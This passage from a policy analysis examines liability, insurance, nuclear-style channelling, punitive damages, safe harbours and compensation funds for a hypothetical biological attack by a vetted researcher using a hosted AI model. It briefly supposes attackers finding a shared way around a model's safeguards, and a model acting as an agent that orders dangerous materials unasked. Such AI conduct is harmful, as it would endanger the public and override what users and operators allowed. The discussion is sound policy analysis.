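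The government has never certified an attack under the Act, so the programme is untested. It expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it to the end of 2034, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. The Senate unanimously passed its own extension on 28 September. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the bills differ, so Congress must agree on one version. Neither bill would require insurers to cover biological attacks.

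### Britain's Pool Re

British insurers and the government set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings made terrorism cover for commercial buildings hard to find. Pool Re is a *reinsurer*, a company that insures other insurers. Its members pass terrorism risks to it, and the Treasury lends it money if its own funds run out.

Pool Re extended its cover to biological attacks in 2003, making it broader in this respect than many American policies. But it covers damage to commercial property and the resulting loss of business, not an enclave's liability to people who fall ill. The law behind it also defines terrorism as acts by people connected with an organisation that uses force to influence a government, which would exclude most researchers acting alone.

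Pool Re buys its own reinsurance, which the Federal Insurance Office puts at £2.85 billion. That includes £100 million from a *catastrophe bond*, whose investors lose money if a large enough attack occurs.

### What outbreaks cost

Estimates of the cost of an outbreak differ enormously, partly because outbreaks do and partly because economists count different things:

| Event | Estimated loss | How the estimate was made |
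|---|---|---|
| Foot-and-mouth disease near Pirbright, 2007 | About £147 million | Government costs plus an estimate of the livestock industry's losses |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | About $320 million | Clean-up costs at contaminated buildings |
| Hypothetical attack exposing 100,000 people | $478 million to $26.2 billion, depending on the disease | Medical costs and the lost earnings of people who fall ill or die |
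| SARS, 2003 | About $40 billion worldwide | A model of the world economy |
| Covid-19 | About $16 trillion in the United States | Lost output plus a money value for deaths and ill health |

The Pirbright figure comes from Iain Anderson's official review. Schmitt and Zacchia (2012) estimated the anthrax clean-up costs, which exclude medical care and the value of the five lives lost. Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid (1997) studied the hypothetical attack. Lee and McKibbin (2004) modelled how SARS affected spending, business costs and investment. Their estimate of the total rose to about $54 billion if investors stayed nervous for longer.

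Cutler and Summers (2020) assumed in their $16 trillion Covid-19 estimate that the pandemic would largely be over by autumn 2021. About half of the estimate is lost economic output. The rest depends on the value they put on a life, roughly $7 million.

A court would award much less than these totals. Victims generally can't recover purely economic loss, which makes up most of the SARS estimate and includes the lost output in the Covid-19 figure. Even so, the anthrax clean-up alone cost 16 times the hypothetical non-profit's $20 million policy. Covid-19 cost the United States about 20 times the $805 billion that the Federal Insurance Office cites as reinsurers' total capital in 2025, and reinsurers also need that capital to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

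No insurance market could cover the worst pandemics in full. Insurers have enough capital to cover a contained attack, such as the one in the invented case, but they are reluctant to risk that capital.

### Why insurers find the risk hard to price

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but there are none for attacks by vetted users with help from a hosted model. One insurer could put the yearly chance of a claim at one in 10,000 and another at one in 1,000, and neither could show that the other was wrong. A fair premium for the non-profit's $20 million policy would be $2,000 under the first estimate and $20,000 under the second.

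An insurer could also face many claims at once. Suppose it sells $20 million policies to 50 enclaves at $20,000 each, collecting $1 million a year. If each enclave has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a claim each year, the chance of two or more claims in a year is less than one in 800. But if all 50 host the same model and attackers find the same way around its safeguards, the insurer could owe $1 billion. A single epidemic could also produce claims against the university, its suppliers and the hospitals that treated the victims, all of which might have the same insurer.

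Secrecy makes the risk harder to estimate. To judge a model, an underwriter would want to know what a malicious user could do with it and how testers got past its filters. A developer has good reason to leave those details out of an insurance application, because they could help an attacker. The developer might also worry that victims' lawyers would later demand the application.

Insurers also need some way to tell a careful operator from a careless one. NTI warned in a 2018 paper on using insurance to reduce biological risks that insurers would probably not set safety conditions until experts agreed on standards. NTI's 2026 framework for managed access could be a starting point.

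In Shavell's model, insurance improves safety if insurers can see how careful a policyholder is, because they can then charge less for good precautions. Otherwise, insurance may make the policyholder less careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. An insurer could easily check that an enclave had installed an output filter, but would find it much harder to know whether the staff read each alert properly.

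## Proposals for strict liability, compulsory insurance and liability limits

If each party in the invented case owes only its own share and no indemnity applies, the victims receive $370 million of their $2 billion. Some proposals would raise that sum or give operators more reason to prevent an attack. Others would limit what careful companies owe so that they keep offering the technology. These aims conflict, and the size of the limit matters a great deal.

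### The nuclear model

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plant owners to buy insurance, makes them share the cost of a large accident, and limits what they owe. The current layers appear in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors:

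| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above | Congress decides whether to pay | No fixed sum |

The owners pay the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Victims could therefore wait more than six years for the whole sum. The owners have never had to pay this layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which produced the most claims, cost the insurers about $71 million.

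Critics call the nuclear liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. The Congressional Research Service compares the more than $90 billion of damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster with the $47.8 billion limit that would apply to a similar accident at three American reactors. Supporters reply that the system guarantees victims a source of money, which ordinary lawsuits don't.

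The arrangement for smaller reactors would suit a non-profit enclave better. The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts buys between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays the rest up to a total of $560 million. Universities with research reactors don't have to buy insurance, and the government covers claims above $250,000, up to $500 million. If Congress treated the hypothetical non-profit like one of these universities, victims would receive about $500 million for claims against it instead of $70 million, but the non-profit would have almost no financial reason to be careful.

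### Channelling

*Channelling* places all liability for a kind of accident on one party, whoever was at fault. Under the international nuclear conventions, that party is the plant's operator. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from an industry body, explains that victims don't have to prove negligence, but can't sue anyone but the operator, such as the supplier of a faulty part. They still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries.

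The United States achieves a similar result differently. American victims can sue the supplier, but the same insurance and government indemnity cover the compensation. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, published by the UK government (2025), allows this alternative. It otherwise requires at least 300 million special drawing rights (an international reserve unit), or roughly $400 million, to be available for victims. A country can normally limit the operator's liability to that sum, or to half of it if public funds pay the rest. Germany, Japan and Switzerland set no limit.

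The Convention also covers harm across borders, which would be important in an epidemic. Countries that join it contribute to an extra fund and normally reserve half of it for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

### Trout's case for applying the model to AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI models should bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for catastrophes and be required to insure against it. The rule would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have caused them.

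Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. A liability limit well above a developer's own wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore make the developer pay more than it does now. Without a limit, premiums would be unaffordable. Trout doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

Compulsory insurance would also correct for optimism about risk. The developers that grow fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and insurance would require them to pay an annual premium against a distant, uncertain loss.

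Trout expects insurers of such large risks to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do. Because they would not be competing, they could fund safety research and inspections that would otherwise help their rivals. Nuclear operators also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

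*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that nuclear insurers put considerable effort into pricing each site by its risk, even though policy limits protect them from the largest losses. The average single-reactor plant pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. At the same rate, $100 million of cover for an enclave would cost about $220,000 a year, but an insurer would probably charge more for a risk with no engineering record.

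Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, develop the idea further. They suggest a mutual, meaning a non-profit insurer that the leading AI companies would own and through which they would insure one another, with the government paying for losses above its limit. If one company couldn't pay what it owed, the rest of the industry might have to cover the remainder. In return for its promise, the government could demand security measures. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of how much a model helps with biological weapons, which no private insurer could produce. (Trout now works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in this market.)

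### Who would pay in the invented case

The nuclear conventions make whoever runs the facility liable, so copying their rule literally would make the non-profit enclave liable for the whole $2 billion. Under Trout's proposal, the developer would be liable instead, and the non-profit would owe victims nothing.

Trout's reason is that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models act more independently and the people deploying them understand them less. This is persuasive when a model does something nobody asked for, but much less so when a researcher deliberately misuses a hosted model, because the operator knows who the researcher is and can close the account. A developer with sole liability could require careful vetting in its contract with the operator, but would still depend on the operator to carry it out.

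A shared pool also needs members that can afford large payments. Suppose an attack caused $2 billion in losses, the law required each enclave to carry $100 million of insurance, and 40 enclaves shared the remaining $1.9 billion. Each would owe $47.5 million, almost everything the hypothetical non-profit owns, so one attack could close most of the enclaves in the country. Six large AI companies sharing the same sum would each owe about $317 million. If the law limited each company's payment to $150 million, victims would receive $1 billion including the insurance, or half their losses.

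### Why deliberate misuse fits less well than an accident

Nuclear law covers deliberate harm. Price-Anderson claims can arise from theft or sabotage. The Convention excuses an operator from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict or insurrection, but has no general exception for crime. National law may let the operator recover what it paid from the individual who intended the damage, although a researcher could repay little of a $2 billion liability.

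Causation would be harder to prove than in a nuclear accident, where investigators can measure radiation and trace it to a plant. Under strict liability, victims of a misused model would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to show that the researcher needed the model to carry out the attack. A statute could presume that a logged answer contributed to an attack unless the operator proved otherwise, but this would go beyond the nuclear rules.

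Channelling all liability to the developer or the operator would also protect the researcher's university, which it should not. The university sees the researcher every day and might be the first to notice a change in behaviour or an odd order for materials. Without liability, it would lose its main legal reason to act on what it saw. Protecting the supplier of a reactor part does less harm, because the supplier is usually far away when an accident happens. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes from nuclear law the principle that operators should be liable for inadequate security. That principle would apply equally to an enclave or an institution that ignored warnings.

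Finally, deliberate misuse differs from accidents because attackers choose their target. An inspector can estimate how often a pump fails, but a malicious researcher will look for the enclave with the weakest checks, so one operator's improvement may just send the attacker to another.

### Compulsory insurance for dangerous research

One proposal specific to biology came out of a dispute over influenza research. In 2012, researchers published experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while opponents feared a pandemic. A US government review then estimated the accident risk numerically but could describe the benefits only in words.

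Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016), in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, suggested a way to avoid comparing the two directly:

1. The law makes a laboratory liable for any accident in a defined class of dangerous research, whether or not it was careless.
2. The laboratory must buy insurance against that liability.
3. The insurer estimates the chance and size of an accident and charges accordingly.
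4. The premium goes into the project's budget, so the funder sees the full cost when it compares grant proposals.

Suppose two projects each need $1 million, and one has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $20 billion of harm. A fair premium for the riskier project is $200,000, so the funder should choose it only if its science is worth at least $200,000 more. Its researchers could also look for a safer method and keep what they save on the premium. Scientists would still judge the science but would leave the risk assessment to specialists.

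Universities would object to the extra cost of insurance premiums. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, answer that governments could raise research budgets to compensate. The public already bears the cost of a disaster, so the premiums would only move that cost to the people who can reduce it.

It is less certain whether insurers could price the risk. A global pandemic would bankrupt even the largest of them, and the market is so small that building a good risk model might cost more than the policies would earn. Farquhar and colleagues propose limiting liability and, if necessary, subsidising the risk models. They note that insurers already price terrorism risk. But none of this supplies the agreed safety standards that NTI found missing in 2018.

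Premiums could also discourage laboratories from reporting near misses, if a report raised the next year's premium. The proposal would forbid such increases. Enclave operators would need the same protection, because they might otherwise be slow to tell their insurers about a suspicious user.

Research might also move to countries without the rule. Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay at the best laboratories anyway, and suggest that leading journals could refuse papers without proof of insurance. That might restrain academics, but not a company that keeps its results secret. The problem is worse for biological models, because a researcher who finds a hosted model too expensive may be able to download a free one without moving abroad.

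The proposal treats insurance as better suited to accidents than to misuse, since it can be very hard to show which research helped an attacker. For such cases, it suggests that a public body estimate the risk of each kind of work and charge the laboratory in advance, so nobody would have to prove the connection afterwards. The weakness is that a public body under political pressure, unlike an insurer, would not lose money by setting the charge too low.

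### How much insurance an enclave would need

Compulsory insurance could solve part of the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, the non-profit could spend $1 million a year on a precaution that cut the yearly chance of the $2 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.04%, but had too little to lose to make this worthwhile. Now suppose the law makes it strictly liable for the whole loss and requires $2 billion of insurance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the figures are:

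| | Yearly premium | Precaution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| With the precaution | $800,000 | $1 million | $1.8 million |

The non-profit saves $200,000 by being careful, as long as the insurer can confirm that the precaution works. With 5,000 users, the enclave could cover the $1.8 million by charging each user $360 a year. With 100 users, it would have to charge $18,000 each, and many academics would leave.

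A liability limit changes the result. If the law requires only $500 million of cover and limits liability to the same sum, the precaution reduces the premium by only $300,000, and the non-profit won't buy it. The limit would have to be about $1.67 billion for the saving to reach $1 million. So a limit low enough to attract insurers could be too low to make an operator careful. A regulator could instead require the precaution directly, but would have to know which precautions work.

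### Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

Existing American law already exposes developers to large claims. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey found that developers could be liable for negligence, defective products or public nuisance, especially if they fell short of the industry's best safety practices. (*Public nuisance* means interfering with a right that the public shares, such as public health.)

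In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says he thinks this exposure is not enough, because victims have to prove negligence and courts rarely award *punitive damages*, which are added to compensation to punish and deter. He would apply strict liability to advanced AI, although courts' current test for abnormally dangerous activities might not cover it, and would let courts award punitive damages much more freely.

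The second change, which is more unusual, addresses the judgment-proof problem. Weil's essay for Noema gives an extreme example, an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts the company responsible. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes making companies pay for that danger earlier, when a smaller incident shows that they took the risk.

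Suppose *U* is the expected harm each year from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, and *n* is the yearly chance of a smaller incident that reveals the same danger. Punitive damages of *U*/*n* in each smaller case then make the company bear the expected cost of the disasters.

Suppose a hosted model creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $1 trillion pandemic, so *U* is $1 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a researcher infects a few people before the police intervene. If five people fall ill and their losses come to $2 million, the court would add $100 million in punitive damages.

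The hypothetical non-profit couldn't pay that award. It has $50 million of its own, and its insurance might not help, because states including New York and California don't allow insurance against punitive damages. If near misses were a hundred times rarer, the award would have to be $10 billion. Weil appears to be aware of this problem. According to a Harvard College (2026) notice of a talk he gave in February, his framework now includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. For that insurance to work here, the statute would have to let it cover punitive damages.

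Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, has four objections to the plan:

- It has no precedent and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The award in the example is 50 times.
- Incidents that reveal the larger danger may be hard to find.
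- Courts would have to guess how closely a small incident is connected with a catastrophe, and different juries would guess very differently.
- The threat is so indirect that a company might get better value from lawyers than from safety work.

In an online discussion, Weil accepted part of the second objection. He conceded that the framework wouldn't work very well if companies expected near misses to be rare, and that companies might learn to prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a filter that stops clumsy attackers might not stop a skilled one. Weil would therefore give the largest awards where preventing the small harm also prevents the large one, which is sensible but makes the jury's task even harder.

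The concession is serious for vetted researchers because there is almost no record of misuse, and a competent attacker with valid access may succeed without first failing in public. An operator might, however, have near misses that hurt nobody, such as when it stops a suspicious user in time. Nobody could sue over these near misses under ordinary tort law, which is fortunate because punishing operators for catching people would discourage them from looking for misuse.

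Trout's alternative is a compulsory government scheme that charges developers a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The fees that nuclear plants once paid for their government indemnity depended only on a reactor's power, so an owner couldn't reduce them by running the plant more safely. A fee per training run would have a similar flaw for hosted biological models, because it wouldn't change if the operator stopped vetting users.

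Other critics would give tort law a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that AI companies put other people at risk without paying for it. For an enclave, the critics seem to have the better argument. A regulator can inspect the vetting before anyone falls ill, and the non-profit's limited assets would weaken the effect of even a perfectly calculated damages award.

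### Accreditation as protection from lawsuits

A *safe harbour* protects a party from liability if it has met a stated standard. In October 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed something close to this for biological harm. *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) argues that small companies and universities can't afford the safety tests the largest developers run, and so risk falling below the industry's standard of care.

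One proposal would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write biosecurity standards after public consultation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would then accredit independent evaluators, who would certify companies that met the standards. Congress would override a narrow set of state AI laws on matters such as biosecurity.

Hopkins and colleagues expect a certificate to be strong evidence of good practice and to "effectively shield" companies from tort claims. It probably would be strong evidence, but they are too confident about the shield unless Congress writes the protection into a statute, because American courts don't treat compliance with industry standards as a complete defence. A certificate also describes what an evaluator saw on a particular day, so it would do little to protect an operator that ignored an alert six months later.

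California's SB 813, introduced in February 2025, would have required courts to presume that developers certified by private organisations had taken reasonable care, unless victims proved otherwise. Hopkins and colleagues object that developers would look for the certifier with the weakest requirements. A single federal standard would avoid that problem, but it would be of little use to an enclave unless it covered vetting and monitoring as well as the model's abilities.

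In the hypothetical case, a certificate might defeat the claim against the developer, in which case victims would lose $100 million. They might receive more in the long run if certification prevented attacks, but that depends on the quality of a standard nobody has written.

### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 already limits liability for a related purpose. It covers sellers of anti-terrorism technology and services approved by the Department of Homeland Security. The department decides how much insurance the seller must carry, and the seller's liability after an attack can't exceed that amount. Victims can't claim punitive damages, and no public fund covers losses above the limit.

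Software that vets users or screens a model's answers for weapons-related content might qualify, but a biological research model wouldn't, because its purpose isn't to stop terrorism. The Act's definition of terrorism requires an unlawful act that uses a method intended to cause mass harm in the United States, but doesn't require a political motive. Unlike the government's terrorism insurance programme, the Act could therefore apply to an attack by a researcher with a private grudge, if the department decided that the attack met the definition.

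The Act may also protect a seller's customers. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert from a hotel in 2017, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued more than 1,000 victims. It asked courts to rule that the Act barred their claims because the concert's security firm had federal approval. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay up to $800 million, and no court ruled on the argument. An operator that bought approved screening software could make the same argument, though probably not against a claim that the operator itself failed to read an alert.

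If the hypothetical non-profit's screening service had approval and the department required $20 million of insurance, the limit would reduce the non-profit's payment on claims the Act covers from $70 million to $20 million. The non-profit would survive the lawsuit, but the victims would receive $50 million less.

### Bills on AI liability

Several recent bills would change what AI developers owe, but many concern mistakes by the model, or actions it takes by itself, rather than a user's crime:

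| Bill | What it would do | Would it apply if a vetted researcher attacked people? |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US Senate, June 2025) | Protect developers that publish certain information about a model from claims over its errors when professionals, such as doctors, use it to serve clients | Almost certainly not, because the researcher has no client and the model made no error |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, September 2025) | Treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings | Possibly, if a court found the misuse foreseeable and a safer design available |
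| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for very large harms, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly, if they publish safety reports | Yes, because the harms include a person's use of a model to make a biological weapon |
| SAFE AI Act (draft in Congress, 2026) | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Probably not, if the model only did what the researcher asked |

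None of the four appears to have become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The AI LEAD Act would help victims most, because it would settle whether a hosted model is a product. But the outcome of a case would probably depend on whether a developer must design its model to guard against criminal misuse, which the Act would leave open.

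The Illinois bill would reduce compensation the most. It covers harms such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, so it would cover the attack in the invented case, which has 5,000 victims. Even a careless developer could owe nothing, and victims would lose the developer's $100 million. But the bill protects only developers that spend more than $100 million on computing to train a model. GPT-Rosalind's developer might qualify, but the maker of a small, specialised protein model probably wouldn't, and neither would a separate non-profit that only hosts one. In a state with joint and several liability, the developer's immunity could leave the university paying even more than it would today.

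Under the SAFE AI Act's wording, a developer would be liable if a researcher asked for a harmless analysis and the model, acting as an agent, ordered dangerous materials without being told to. If the researcher had told the model to order them, victims would probably have to rely on the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

### Public compensation funds

A compensation fund pays people who were hurt, without deciding who was at fault. The long-running US vaccine injury programme, for example, is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong, but in exchange they must normally apply to the programme before they can sue. Payments can be modest, with a limit of $250,000 for a death.

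The best precedent for compensating victims of a deliberate attack is the fund that Congress set up after 11 September 2001. It originally paid about $7 billion to roughly 5,500 people who were injured or had lost a relative. Those who accepted gave up their right to sue the airlines, whose liability Congress had limited to their insurance coverage. About 97% of the bereaved families took part. In Great Britain, a standing scheme pays people injured in violent crimes up to £500,000 each, and American states have similar schemes, usually with much lower limits.

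A fund avoids most of the difficulties that victims of a misused model would face. They would only have to show that they caught the disease in the attack, without finding the operator's logs or proving that the researcher needed the model. The fund could also pay within months, whereas Maureen Stevens waited more than ten years after her husband's death for a settlement.

Tran questions whether taxpayers should support private technology in this way. AI products less obviously benefit the public than vaccines do. An enclave whose users develop vaccines has a better claim to taxpayer support than most AI companies, but any drug companies it also serves could reasonably contribute.

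The other objection is that a fund does nothing to make operators careful. To address this, the fund could pay victims first and then sue whoever was negligent. In the invented case, it would pay the full $2 billion and might recover $370 million from the three organisations. Taxpayers would bear the other $1.63 billion, or about $5 per American. Operators would face the same claims as now, but from a single well-funded opponent. A fund could also charge each enclave according to its risk, but it would then have to solve the same pricing problem that insurers face.

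Even a government fund could not have replaced the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States. A legislature that sets up a fund after an attack may also exclude foreigners, whereas the nuclear conventions forbid discrimination between victims by nationality or residence.

### Comparing the proposals

The table assumes the invented case, with several-only liability and a university that can pay its own share:

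| Proposal | What victims receive | Incentive to take care | Effect on willingness to host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear model, with $100 million of insurance and $150 million from each of six developers | $1 billion, without proving negligence | Good for members that inspect one another, but poor for the university | Probably positive, because the cost is known in advance |
| Compulsory insurance | Up to the required cover, if the law bars exclusions for crime, disease and AI | Good if the cover is large and the insurer can check precautions | Negative for small enclaves |
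| Strict liability with punitive damages | Little more than $370 million, unless insurance is also compulsory | Strong for a rich developer, weak for a poor non-profit | Strongly negative |
| Liability limits and safe harbours | $370 million or less | Depends on the standard that earns the protection | Positive |
| Public fund | Up to $2 billion | None, unless the fund can sue or charge by risk | Neutral, or positive if the fund replaces lawsuits |

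A public fund is the best option for victims, and the only one of the five proposals that deals well with the problem of proof. It would work better alongside compulsory insurance for operators and developers, because the fund could then sue parties able to pay. They may be unable to get that insurance unless their liability is limited. If so, the limit should not protect an operator that skipped its own checks or left an alert unread, since those are the failures it can most easily avoid.

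Developers' willingness to host models in enclaves could matter more than the amounts set for insurance or liability limits. A developer that finds hosting too expensive can abandon the model, which may prevent a vaccine from being developed, or publish it for anyone to download, with no vetting or monitoring. The EU's exemption for free software already favours open release. If a new law imposed strict liability and compulsory insurance on enclaves but not on developers who openly released equally dangerous models, it would penalise the safer choice.
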